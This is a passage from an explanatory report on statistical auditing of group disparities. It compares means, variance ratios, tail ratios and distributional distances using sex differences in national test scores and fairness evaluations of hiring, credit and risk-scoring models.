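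*Variability Matters* (Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller, 2020) describes a real case of this kind. In several northern European populations, people of higher socioeconomic status drink more alcohol on average, but people of lower status are overrepresented among both heavy drinkers and abstainers. Comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that heavy drinking is more common in the higher-status group.

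### What each ratio misses

A variance ratio does not detect a difference in means. It is 1 in the shift case, even though group B has the advantage at every cut-off. It is 1.2 in both the spread case and the combined case.

It also doesn't show which tail differs. In the spread case, group B's tail ratio is 1.49 both above 2 and below −2. In the combined case, it is 2.21 above 2 but 0.98 below −2, because the higher mean adds to the effect of the wider spread at the top and offsets it at the bottom. Baye and Monseur found this pattern in the 2012 mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, averaged over 68 countries and regions. Boys were 0.21 standard deviations ahead of girls at the 95th percentile but nearly level with them at the 5th.

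Overall variance can predict the tails even less well when scores are not normally distributed. He and Wong (2021), in *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, gave creativity tests to 206 undergraduates in Hong Kong. Men's scores generally varied more, and men were consistently overrepresented among low scorers, but the pattern among high scorers on the verbal tasks was mixed. A sample that small has few people in its tails, so this is weak evidence about men and women, but it shows why one cannot infer both tails from a single VR.

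The VR can be 1 even when the difference between groups is larger still. Suppose nine people in group A score 48 and one scores 68, while nine people in group B score 52 and one scores 32. Both groups have a mean of 50 and a variance of 36, so d is 0 and the VR is 1. With a pass mark of 60, one person in A passes and nobody in B does. With a pass mark of 50, one person in A passes and nine in B do. The distributions are mirror images, with a long upper tail in A and a long lower tail in B. Wensink and colleagues suggest reporting skew, which measures this asymmetry, alongside the variance when the question is who crosses a threshold.

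A tail ratio would reveal the problem in this example, but only if the auditor picked a cut-off where the groups clearly differ. In the combined case, about 98% of group A and 95% of group B score below 2, and the ratio above 2 would be the same however their scores were spread below that point. Above the cut-off, a narrow pass and a perfect score count equally.

Reporting tail ratios at several high and low cut-offs deals with most of this. In *The S-Index*, Del Giudice (2023) instead tries to compress the information into one number. The S-index uses each group's proportion of the people at three scores: the midpoint between the two group means, and the scores 3 overall standard deviations above and below it. The index is positive when one group's proportion rises from the lowest score to the highest, as in the shift case, and negative when one group is more common at both extremes than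 in the middle, as in the spread case.

The S-index formula gives 0.29 in the shift case, −0.38 in the spread case and −0.27 in the combined case. The combined case has the smallest absolute value, even though its disparity at the top is by far the largest, because the index averages the two ends and there is little disparity at the bottom. Del Giudice calls S a broad-brush summary that cannot replace a detailed look at the data, and that warning seems apt for an auditor who cares about one end of the scale.

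The same paper points out that tail ratios exaggerate fluctuations when one group is nearly absent from the tail. If the groups are of equal size and the ratio climbs from 20 to 200, the larger group's proportion of the tail rises only from 95% to 99.5%. Reporting the proportion next to the ratio helps readers judge whether a large change in the ratio reflects a large change in the tail's composition.

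### Modelled and counted tail ratios

The tail ratios in the worked cases come from a formula, but an auditor who has the individual scores can count the people beyond the cut-off instead. The two methods can give very different answers.

One of Hedges and Nowell's sources was Project Talent, which tested 73,425 American 15-year-olds in 1960. On its mathematics scale, boys averaged 0.12 standard deviations higher than girls, and the VR was 1.20. The tail ratios from Hedges and Nowell's counts appear below, beside those that two normal distributions with the same d and VR would produce, assuming equal numbers of boys and girls.

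| Part of the pooled distribution | Boys per girl, counted | Boys per girl, normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Top 5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Top 3% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The model correctly predicts that boys' overrepresentation grows towards the top, but it overestimates the imbalance in the top 10% and underestimates it nearly threefold in the top 1%. Chance probably doesn't explain these errors, since the top 1% contains roughly 700 people. More likely, the scores were not normally distributed, which the mean and variance cannot reveal.

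Departures from normality are common. *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence* (Johnson, Carothers and Deary, 2008) found substantial ones in two surveys that tested whole populations of 11-year-olds in Scotland. AI scores may depart further from normality because many have a ceiling. If a group averages 85 on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 12, the normal model puts 11% of its members above the maximum possible score.

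Even if scores are close to normal, the formula magnifies small errors in its inputs. In the combined case, which has a VR of 1.2, the tail ratio beyond 3 standard deviations is 3.9. It would be 2.8 with a VR of 1.1 and 5.2 with a VR of 1.3. Beyond 1 standard deviation, raising the VR from 1.1 to 1.3 moves the ratio only from 1.40 to 1.52. Del Giudice likewise finds modelled tail ratios most fragile when the groups differ little and the cut-off is extreme. Group differences are small in many AI audits, and any tool that picks a handful of people from thousands uses an extreme cut-off.

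Large variance ratios (VRs) are especially suspect because, as Del Giudice notes, they typically come from long tails, outliers, or scores bunched at a floor or ceiling. All of these violate the normal model, so the model is least likely to hold for the VRs that produce the most extreme modelled tail ratios. How far the scale itself can produce a gap at the extremes is discussed later.

Tail ratios calculated by counting people can be infinite or very imprecise. On several of the science and vocational tests that Hedges and Nowell studied, no girls scored in the top 3% or 1%, which makes the ratio of boys to girls infinite. On a test of automotive knowledge from another survey, the ratio in the top 5% was 464, with a standard error of 702. Whole-point scores cause a different problem, because the desired percentile may fall between two possible scores. On one test, two wrong answers put someone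 at the 96th percentile and three at the 93rd, so no cut-off gave exactly the top 5%, and Hedges and Nowell used the nearest percentile available. An auditor of a language model that grades résumés from 1 to 10 will often have this problem, and may have to use the 12% who scored 9 or more in place of the top 5%.

If an auditor has the raw scores and enough people from both groups lie beyond the cut-off, counting them is better than using the formula. The formula is useful when a vendor has published only means and standard deviations, or when too few people lie in the tail to give a reliable count. If the modelled and counted ratios agree at a cut-off that many people clear, it is reasonable to extrapolate to a slightly higher cut-off, but the Project Talent scores show that agreement in the top 3% does not guarantee agreement in the top 1%.

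## Where have averages hidden gaps at the extremes of test scores?

The richest evidence on this question comes from sex differences in school and mental tests. Since 1960, researchers have tested national samples of tens of thousands of young people, enough to count who reaches the top 5% without relying on a normal curve. Boys' and girls' averages are usually close, so comparing only averages will miss a large gap at the extremes. Because there are about as many boys as girls, the number of boys per girl in a tail is close to the tail ratio. Researchers dispute how far biology, schooling and social expectations cause these differences, but comparing the statistics doesn't require settling that.

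### Six American surveys

Much of the early evidence came from people who were easy to test. Hedges and Nowell point out that one influential review mixed a national sample with Harvard undergraduates, and that studies of gifted children relied on volunteers. They reanalysed six surveys that each used a national probability sample, in which every member of a defined population has a known chance of selection. Weighting the results to account for those chances gives estimates for the whole population.

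| Survey | Tested in | People tested | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Talent | 1960 | 73,425 | All 15-year-olds |
| National Longitudinal Study of the High School Class of 1972 (NLS-72) | 1972 | 16,860 | Students in the last year of high school |
| National Longitudinal Study of Youth (NLSY) | 1980 | 11,914 | People aged 15 to 22 |
| High School and Beyond (HS&B) | 1980 | 25,069 | Students in the last year of high school |
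| National Educational Longitudinal Study (NELS:88) | 1992 | 24,599 | Students who were in eighth grade in 1988 |
| National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) | 1971–1992 | Varies | 17-year-olds in school |

How a survey defines its population affects the tails more than the average. Project Talent added a sample of 15-year-olds who had dropped out, were seriously ill or lived in institutions. NLS-72 and HS&B covered only students in the last year of high school, so they missed everyone who had already dropped out, probably including some of the people who would have scored lowest.

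Hedges and Nowell calculated d as boys minus girls, using the whole-population standard deviation, and put the boys' variance on top in the variance ratio (VR). They set the tail cut-offs at pooled percentiles and estimated the number of boys per girl beyond each one. These are some of their results:

| Test and survey | d | VR | Boys per girl, bottom 10% | Boys per girl, top 10% | Boys per girl, top 5% |
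|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies, NELS:88 | 0.04 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| Mathematics, NELS:88 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Nonverbal reasoning, Project Talent | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Reading, HS&B | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Reading, NELS:88 | −0.09 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reading, Project Talent | −0.15 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Science, NELS:88 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
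| Mathematics, HS&B | 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 1.67 | 2.06 |
| Word memory, Project Talent | −0.32 | 0.82 | 1.56 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Mechanical reasoning, Project Talent | 0.83 | 1.45 | 0.36 | 8.50 | 11.00 |

The social studies test is the clearest case of a hidden gap. Boys and girls differed on average by a d of only 0.04, which no common threshold would flag. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen boy would outscore a randomly chosen girl about 51 times in 100. But the top 5% contained 174 boys for every 100 girls, so comparing averages would miss a large disparity if the test were used to award scholarships to top scorers.

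The variance ratio would have given some warning in social studies, but much less in mathematics, where it was only 1.06. Project Talent's test of nonverbal reasoning has almost the same d and VR as that mathematics test, and the normal formula from the previous section predicts nearly the same imbalance in the top 5% for each, about 1.2 boys per girl. The actual ratios were 1.64 for mathematics and 1.00 for nonverbal reasoning. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. An auditor who knew only the mean and variance gaps could not have detected this difference.

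A small mean gap often comes with no gap in the tails. In nonverbal reasoning and on the HS&B reading test, the averages were level, and the tails were level within sampling error. In the first four rows of this table, assuming that every d near zero hides a tail gap would be wrong for as many tests as assuming that none does.

In reading, the average hid a gap among the lowest scorers. Girls in NELS:88 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than boys on average, less than half of what Cohen called a small difference, but there were 175 boys for every 100 girls in the lowest tenth. In Project Talent, girls had a somewhat larger average lead, but the top 5% was evenly split between boys and girls. A school that relied on averages would have underestimated how many boys needed extra reading lessons and overestimated the share of girls among prize winners.

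In mechanical reasoning, by contrast, the averages already show a large gap (d = 0.83). The tail ratio of 11 adds only information about how extreme the imbalance becomes in the tail.

Boys' scores had a higher variance, usually by 3% to 15%, in all but two of the tests for which Hedges and Nowell could compare variances. The exceptions were Project Talent's word-memory test and the NLSY's coding-speed test, with a variance ratio of 0.98. Girls had the higher average on both.

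NAEP repeated equivalent tests over two decades, so its results show how a mean and a variance changed together. In science, d fell from 0.33 in 1977 to 0.23 in 1992, while the VR rose from 1.08 to 1.20. Although d fell by almost a third, the number of boys per girl in the top 5% would have fallen only from 2.3 to 2.2 if scores were normally distributed. The fall in d is small enough to be chance. Even if it was real, the rise in the VR would have cancelled nearly all of its effect at the top.

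Earlier studies of gifted children had found far more boys than girls among the highest scorers in mathematics, but critics suspected that the way researchers recruited the children produced the imbalance. In these surveys, which did not select participants for talent, Hedges and Nowell found ratios of boys to girls as high as 5 to 1 in the top 3% and 7 to 1 in the top 1%, so selection need not be the cause.

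### The same pattern in other countries

TIMSS (Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study) and PIRLS (Progress in International Reading Literacy Study) test children in particular school grades, and PISA tests 15-year-olds. Twelve databases from these three international programmes, starting in 1995, provide 1,654 comparisons of boys' and girls' scores, each in one subject and one country. Boys' variance was larger in 93% of the comparisons, and significantly larger in 48%. Girls' variance was significantly larger in only two comparisons. The average VR was 1.14, the same as in the NELS:88 social studies test.

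These databases also show the size of the gap in points at different levels of achievement. One measure of the gap at the 5th percentile is the girls' 5th-percentile score minus the boys', divided by the pooled standard deviation. In reading, girls led by 0.34 standard deviations on average across the surveys, by 0.45 at the 5th percentile and by 0.23 at the 95th. The gap was therefore about twice as large for the weakest readers as for the strongest. The 5th-percentile gap was widest in PISA 2012, at 0.58.

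The normal model fits the reading scores well. Boys' variance was about 15% larger, and two normal curves with that variance ratio and a mean gap of 0.34 would differ by 0.45 at the 5th percentile and 0.23 at the 95th, exactly as observed. Averaging over many countries smooths out irregularities in individual tests, and the 5th percentile is not very far into the tail. The model failed on Project Talent's mathematics scores in the top 1% of a single test.

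In mathematics, the mean gap was close to zero, with boys ahead by 0.04 in primary school and 0.07 in secondary school. Among the lowest scorers, the two groups were level or girls were slightly ahead. Among the highest scorers, boys were ahead in every survey, by as much as 0.24 at the 95th percentile in PISA 2003. The pattern in science was similar, with boys' lead at the top about twice their average lead.

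The 2025 PISA results are even closer to the spread case. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the tests, according to the OECD, which runs them. It reports that the average science scores of boys and girls hardly differed, but girls were 12 points ahead among the lowest achievers and boys were 10 points ahead among the highest. These gaps nearly cancel in the average, but the first would matter to a school deciding who needs extra help, and the second to a university with few places in physics.

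The size of the variance gap varies by country. In data up to 2016 from more than 100 countries, the average VR was 1.12 in mathematics, 1.16 in reading and 1.13 in science. In mathematics it ranged from 0.96 in Algeria to 1.43 in Saudi Arabia, and in reading from 0.96 to 1.75 in the same two countries, although Algeria's reading figure comes from a single test. If boys and girls had equal average reading scores and the scores were normally distributed, a VR of 0.96 would mean 0.9 boys per girl below a cut-off two standard deviations under the girls' mean, while a VR of 1.75 would mean 2.9.

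Country and test characteristics together accounted for 54% of the variation in VRs in reading and 31% in mathematics. The best single predictor was the mean gap. Where girls did better relative to boys, boys' scores were relatively more spread out. This is a correlation across countries and surveys, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate one gap from the other.

Large samples can also fail to show greater variability among boys. Esposito, Giofrè and Toffalini (2025), in *Sex differences in variability*, pooled mathematics and reading results for more than 26 million Italian children in second, fifth and eighth grade. Boys varied more in mathematics, especially in more developed regions, where the sex differences were larger. Reading showed no clear pattern, although boys tended to vary more where girls were further ahead. Lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. Reading had the largest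 average variance ratio in the international tests, so two well-run testing programmes can produce different results for the same skill.

*Sex differences in cognition* (Giofrè, Esposito and Amoretti, 2024) combined results from the Wechsler tests for children, a widely used set of IQ tests. Boys' scores varied more in several abilities, including visual processing, while girls' scores varied more in processing speed. There was no difference in short-term verbal memory. The sex with the higher average often had more variable scores too, and a later section examines whether this link comes partly from the scale.

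### High and low performers in TIMSS 2023

The international mean gap in TIMSS 2023 mathematics scores does not show how the gap varied between countries. TIMSS's *Average Mathematics Achievement for Girls and Boys* (2024) gives international fourth-grade averages of 498 for girls and 508 for boys, a difference of 11 points before rounding. TIMSS set its scale in 1995 to have a standard deviation of 100, so the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. *Average Achievement for Girls and Boys (Grade 4)*, by von Davier, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), reports that boys had a significantly higher average in 40 of 58 countries and girls in one. That country was South Africa, where girls led by 29 points. In eighth grade, boys were ahead in 21 of 42 countries and girls in four, according to *Average Achievement for Girls and Boys (Grade 8)*, by von Davier, Kennedy and Reynolds.

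TIMSS also reports the share of students who reach fixed scores, which it calls benchmarks. The lowest is 400 and the highest, "advanced", is 625. Eck, Hencke and colleagues (2026), in *Girls Losing Ground*, a brief from UNESCO and the association that runs TIMSS, compared boys and girls at these two benchmarks from 1995 to 2023. To keep the trends comparable, they included only education systems that had taken part at least four times: 47 in fourth grade and 38 in eighth. (An education system is usually a country, but can be a region such as Flemish Belgium.) For 2023, the shares of systems with a significant gap were:

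| Comparison | Boys did better | No significant gap | Girls did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, average score | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Grade 4, reaching the advanced benchmark | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Grade 4, reaching the low benchmark | 21% | 77% | 2% |
| Grade 8, average score | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Grade 8, reaching the advanced benchmark | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Grade 8, reaching the low benchmark | 17% | 72% | 11% |

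In fourth grade, four out of five systems had a mean gap in boys' favour and nearly as many had a gap at the top, but only one in five had a gap at the bottom. Boys would show this pattern if they had both a slightly higher average and a wider spread, like group B in the combined case.

In 1995, according to Eck and colleagues, boys had a higher average in 52% of the fourth-grade systems but were significantly more likely to reach the advanced benchmark in only 15%. Girls were more likely to miss the low benchmark in 30%. When boys had the higher average, gaps were therefore more common at the bottom of the scale in 1995 and at the top in 2023. The average alone could not have shown this difference.

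These percentages show how often gaps were significant, not how large they were, so one should not read too much into them. In a country such as Singapore, where fourth-graders average about 615, few children score below 400, and a real difference in that small group is hard to detect. Differences at the advanced benchmark are also hard to detect in countries with low averages, where few children reach it. Eck and colleagues found that the trend in the averages held when they excluded differences of under 10 points. For the benchmarks, an auditor would also want the percentages of boys and girls in each country.

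### Volunteers, school grades and lopsided distributions

In American talent searches, 12- and 13-year-olds take the SAT, a university entrance test designed for students about five years older. Because the test is so hard for them, it can separate children who would all get the maximum score on an ordinary school test. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley reported that among 40,000 such children, 13 boys scored 700 or more out of 800 in mathematics for every girl who did.

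In *Sex differences in the right tail of cognitive abilities*, Wai, Cacchio and colleagues (2010) used 1,173,350 SAT scores to follow the ratio over 30 years of another search, run by Duke University.

| Years | Boys per girl, 500 or more | Boys per girl, 600 or more | Boys per girl, 700 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1985 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| 1986–1990 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 1991–1995 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
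| 2006–2010 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The ratio at 700 fell by more than two thirds in about a decade and then levelled off. On the ACT, a rival entrance test, the ratio at a comparable score was 2.6 in the last period. A fall that steep does not require a large change in the whole distribution. In the combined case, removing group B's mean lead of 0.2 would halve the tail ratio beyond 4 standard deviations.

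These figures describe only the children who entered the search. To qualify for Duke's search, a child had to score in the top 5% on an earlier test, overall or in one part of it, so some entrants qualified through verbal scores. Families then decided whether to take part. The ratio would be too high if girls who were good at mathematics entered less often than equally good boys, and too low if they entered more often. Even with more than a million scores, Wai and colleagues had to combine years because in some years no girl reached the highest levels.

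School grades are less lopsided than scores on these tests. Pooled results from 227 studies, covering more than 1.6 million school and university students, show that girls earn higher grades on average and that their grades vary less. Among school pupils, girls' grades were 7.6% less variable than boys' in science and mathematics and 13.3% less variable in other subjects, measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

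Comparing coefficients of variation is not interchangeable with using the variance ratio (VR), because a group with a higher mean has a lower coefficient of variation even if its standard deviation is the same. Girls' mean grades were 3.1% higher in science and mathematics and 7.8% higher in other subjects. Removing the effect of the means gives VRs of roughly 1.10 for science and mathematics and 1.16 for other subjects, so the difference between the two subject groups shrinks but does not disappear. In simulations based on the pooled results, the top 10% contained equal numbers of boys and girls in science and mathematics, and more girls than boys in other subjects.

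Girls' higher average offsets boys' wider spread at that cut-off. But most grading scales cannot separate the best student in a hundred from the best in a thousand, so there could be a shortage of girls among the very best that grades don't show.

The third limit is that score distributions can be asymmetric. The two Scottish surveys in *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence* covered whole age groups, so neither volunteering nor dropping out could distort the results. On a scale with an average of 100, the most common score was about 105, and scores were more spread out below that peak than above it. The distribution resembled a mixture of two normal curves, a large one for ordinary variation and a small one, centered on lower scores, for children with conditions that cause intellectual disability.

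A mixture like that can make the VR misleading about top scores. Suppose that 98% of girls and 96% of boys score on one normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while the other 2% of girls and 4% of boys score on a curve of the same width centred on 55. The VR is then 1.14, the same as the international average for school tests. Two single normal curves with the same means and variances as the girls' and boys' scores would put 1.17 boys per girl above 130. The actual ratio in this example is 0.98, because the extra variance among boys comes entirely from low scores.

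In Scotland this was only part of the story, since boys varied more than girls even above the peak.

### From test scores to machine scores

The arithmetic of means, variances and tails is the same for AI outputs as for test scores. A national test with a d of 0.03 can have 1.64 boys per girl in its top 5%, so a vendor who reports a d of 0.03 for a hiring tool has not shown that its shortlists are balanced. Adding a variance ratio of 1.06 would not show this either. The vendor would need to count the people from each group above the cut-off, and a second count at the low end takes little extra work once the scores are available.

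Boys' greater spread on school tests is no reason to expect a language model to give men more variable scores than women. The spread of a model's scores depends on its input documents, its instructions and how it converts a judgment into a number. Even among children, which sex's scores vary more depends on the skill and the test, as the Wechsler results show. An auditor should therefore check for a variance gap in either direction and should not use 1.14 to predict its size.

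An audit of machine scores must also separate differences already in the human marks from differences the model adds, which school surveys don't need to do. An essay-scoring model that copies human marks will also copy any difference in spread between boys' and girls' marks, so a VR above 1 need not reflect an error by the model. A name-swap test avoids this problem because both groups' scores come from the same documents.

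Applicant pools resemble talent searches more than Project Talent because people choose whether to apply, and recruiters or earlier software may have removed some of them before the tool assigns a score. The tail ratio among the remaining applicants is still the right number for an employer who wants to know who will reach the interview, but it may be quite different in another firm's pool. Old counts can also be unreliable. The ratio in Duke's search fell from 13.5 to 3.9 over about ten years as school populations changed, and a hiring tool's ratio could change much faster because a vendor can replace the model in an afternoon.

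School tests are also designed to spread scores out. They combine many questions into a fine scale, and their designers try to keep most students below the maximum score. A model that rates each résumé from 1 to 10 has a coarser scale, and it may give so many applicants the top score that the top 1% cannot be separated from the rest.

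## What do measures of the whole distribution detect?

Means, variances and tail ratios each describe one feature of a distribution, and each can miss a difference that lies elsewhere. A distributional distance is a number that is zero only when two score distributions are identical, so in principle it responds to any disparity. The auditor also does not have to choose a cut-off. Several researchers have proposed replacing the gap in means with such distances. These distances detect disparities that means miss, but they are much less sensitive to differences at the extremes than one might expect.

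### Five ways to measure the gap

Both groups' CDFs can be plotted on one graph, with scores on the horizontal axis and the share of each group at or below each score on the vertical axis. If the distributions are identical, the two curves coincide.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. In the ten-person groups from the first section, the largest gap is two people in ten, so the distance is 0.2. This is also the largest difference in pass rates that any cut-off could produce.

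The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the curves. One can also calculate it by sorting each group from lowest to highest, pairing people of equal rank, and averaging the absolute gaps between their scores. In the same example, A's 38 goes with B's 20, A's 42 with B's 30, and so on up to A's 62 with B's 80. The average gap is 8 points, which is the smallest average change in scores that would make the groups match. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) describes the distance as the average absolute gap across ranks.

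The area between densities compares the share of each group that falls in each part of the scale. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap, and half of it is the total variation distance. If an auditor sorts the ten-person groups into three bands (below 40, from 40 up to 60, and 60 or above), the shares differ by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the area is 0.8. With bands one point wide, the area would be 1.2, because six people in each group have a score that nobody in the other group has. The area therefore depends on how the auditor smooths the data.

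The Cramér–von Mises measure squares the vertical gap between the CDFs and averages it over everyone's scores. The Anderson–Darling measure first divides each squared gap by H(1 − H), where H is the share of all people at or below that score:

Cramér–von Mises = average of (CDF of A − CDF of B)²

Anderson–Darling = average of (CDF of A − CDF of B)² / [H(1 − H)]

H(1 − H) is 0.25 at the median and about 0.01 at the 99% quantile, so a gap of the same size counts 25 times as much at the 99% quantile as at the median. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026) presents all three CDF-based measures as complements to mean differences and variance ratios for checking whether the groups in a medical study are comparable. Linden uses sums, which grow with the number of people, but averages describe the size of a disparity better.

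Machine-learning researchers use several of these measures as training targets. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025), for instance, lists the Wasserstein, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances as ways to measure how far a model is from parity.

### Models trained to equal means

Han and colleagues set two requirements for a measure of disparity. The first, "sufficiency", requires the measure to be zero exactly when the distributions are identical. The gap in means fails this requirement because it can be zero when the distributions differ. In their toy example from the section on standardized mean differences, the gap in means is zero, but the area between the CDFs is 0.16.

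The second requirement, "fidelity", is that the value should stay the same after a reversible transformation of the scores, such as squaring every score between 0 and 1. The area between densities meets both requirements. The area between CDFs meets only the first, because stretching part of the scale enlarges any area between the curves there.

Han and colleagues then measured the employment model mentioned earlier, which they had trained with and without a penalty on the gap between men's and women's mean scores. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess a person's group from the score and the first network learns to prevent it. These are averages over ten runs, for scores between 0 and 1:

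| Training method | Mean gap | Area between CDFs | Area between densities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.42 | 81.8% |
| Penalty on the mean gap | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 81.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 77.7% |

The penalty removed 94% of the mean gap but only about half of each area. Before the penalty, the mean gap and the area between CDFs were almost equal, so one sex must have been ahead at nearly every cut-off. Afterwards, the area was about eight times the mean gap because most of the remaining differences pointed in opposite directions and cancelled in the average.

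Adversarial training brought the distributions much closer together but lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the conflict between parity and accuracy. That seems right for this data set, since the penalty barely reduced accuracy only because it did so little to bring the distributions together.

A model can also improve on one of the two areas and get worse on the other. On a task of predicting which face photographs people had labelled attractive, the penalty cut the mean gap from 0.44 to 0.14 and the area between CDFs from 0.44 to 0.17, but the area between densities rose from 0.47 to 0.66. The area between densities doesn't measure how far apart the groups' scores are. If the scores don't overlap at all, it is 2 whether they are one point apart or fifty. The area between CDFs is therefore the better choice for an auditor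 who cares how far behind a group is. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of such conflicts, calculated by putting several metrics on a common scale and averaging the differences between them.

### Pass rates averaged over every cut-off

The vertical gap between two groups' CDFs at any cut-off is the difference in their pass rates. For scores from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore the average size of that difference when the cut-off is picked at random. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) interprets the distance this way for business decisions. *findr* (2026), a method for building credit-risk models, penalizes the distance during training because a correction tuned to one cut-off may stop working when the lender changes the cut-off.

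Picking a cut-off at random from the scale gives two equally long parts of the scale the same weight, even if hardly anyone scores in one and half the applicants score in the other. Becker and colleagues point out that somebody could exploit this by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups agree and squeezing the parts where they differ. The Wasserstein distance would fall as a share of the scale, although every applicant would keep the same rank.

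Their standardized version is the expected difference in pass rates between groups when a person is picked at random and everyone who ranks higher passes. It depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it. This makes scores on different scales comparable, such as a probability and the raw number from which a model calculates it.

Becker and colleagues apply the same idea to people with the same recorded outcome, such as borrowers who repaid, which lets them compare it with older measures based on the ROC curve. For each cut-off, that curve plots the share of people with good outcomes who pass against the share of people with bad outcomes who pass. It shows how well a score separates the two outcomes within one group, so comparing two groups' curves shows whether the score works better for one of them. But if a model took 10 points off everyone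 in group B, B's ROC curve would not change, even though B would do worse at any common cut-off.

Comparing ROC curves can hide group disparities, as it does with the COMPAS criminal-risk score. Becker and colleagues reversed the score so that a high value meant low risk. The pass rate for Black defendants was on average 16 percentage points lower than for white defendants among people who did not reoffend, and 15 points lower among those who did. The average gap between the two groups' ROC curves was only 0.016, which could easily be due to chance.

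In another test, a logistic regression used US census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. The gap between the ROC curves for women and men was 0.050 and mostly favoured women, because the score separated high and low earners better among women. But at every cut-off applied to both sexes, women passed less often than men, by an average of 11 percentage points among high earners and 16 among everyone else.

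A cross-group version of the ROC comparison compares people with good outcomes in one group to people with bad outcomes in the other. It did detect the COMPAS gap, with a value of 0.273. But neither ROC measure changed in a simulation where the score gap between the groups steadily widened among people with good outcomes. Becker and colleagues prove that if their two outcome-based measures are both zero, both ROC measures must also be zero, and that the reverse does not hold.

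These outcome-based measures need a reliable record of what happened to each person. An employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor of a hiring tool may have to compare all applicants. As a compromise, Ghassemi and colleagues propose measuring the distance separately at each level of a legitimate feature, such as income, and then combining the results. For the lender in the first section, the distance between men and women is zero overall but 0.20 at every income level.

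### Small distances with large gaps in the tails

All of these measures are zero only at parity. It doesn't follow that they are large when the disparity at the extremes is large. The three worked cases give the following values, with both groups the same size:

| Measure | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.080 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.200 | 0.076 | 0.201 |
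| Becker and colleagues' standardized version | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| Area between densities | 0.159 | 0.088 | 0.168 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.0037 | 0.0003 | 0.0036 |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.0191 | 0.0022 | 0.0195 |

Every measure detects the spread case, where the standardized mean difference is exactly zero. But no measure shows a disparity more than 6% larger in the combined case than in the shift case, and two show a slightly smaller one, although the combined case's tail ratio beyond 3 standard deviations is about twice as high. By every measure, the disparity is also much smaller in the spread case than in the other two, even though the spread case has a higher tail ratio at that cut-off than the shift case.

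The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance misses this because the largest difference in pass rates occurs at a cut-off near many people's scores. In the combined case, that cut-off is about half a standard deviation above group A's mean. Further out, so few people remain that the pass rates cannot differ by much. For the hiring tool in the first section, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is about 0.10 and the Wasserstein-1 distance is 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. You could not tell from either number that group B outnumbers group A by ten to one in the top 2%, because the pass rates at that cut-off differ by only 3.3 percentage points.

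The distance between two groups' score distributions can be small even when a cut-off excludes everyone in only one group. Suppose two groups of 10,000 have identical scores, with 100 people in each scoring 95 and everyone else below 85. If a faulty model gives the top 100 scorers in group A an 85 instead, nobody in group A clears a cut-off of 90, while 100 people in group B still do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups is only 0.01, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.1 points.

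Anderson–Darling's extra weight on the tails helps less than its reputation suggests. In the combined case, the squared gap between the CDFs is one-ninth as large at a score of 2 as at 0.5, but the measure weights it only about six times as heavily. There are also far fewer people near 2 to contribute to the average. In Linden's simulations, the Anderson–Darling test was strongly sensitive to differences that lay in the tails, but detecting those is a different task from detecting a tail gap on top of a shift in the whole distribution.

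Some statisticians regard insensitivity to extreme scores as an advantage. *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging* (2018) compares Cramér–von Mises with the energy distance, a related measure that weights every part of the score range equally. Cramér–von Mises gives most weight to common scores, so a few extreme observations cannot dominate it. This is a drawback when auditing a selective shortlist, because the auditor is interested in those extreme observations.

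The energy distance also has difficulty detecting differences in the tails. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) tested it on simulated distributions that differed only above a certain point. The true energy distance between such distributions is never zero, but estimates of it showed the difference more clearly as the samples grew.

These measures count gaps in both directions as positive, so chance can also produce a distance where there is no disparity. Rousselet (2020) drew 300 scores for each of two groups from the same normal distribution and got a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.05, more than twice the true value in the spread case.

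### Who is behind, and at which scores

A distance also stays the same if the groups swap places. A Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.2 does not show which group has the lower scores, or whether that differs between parts of the scale.

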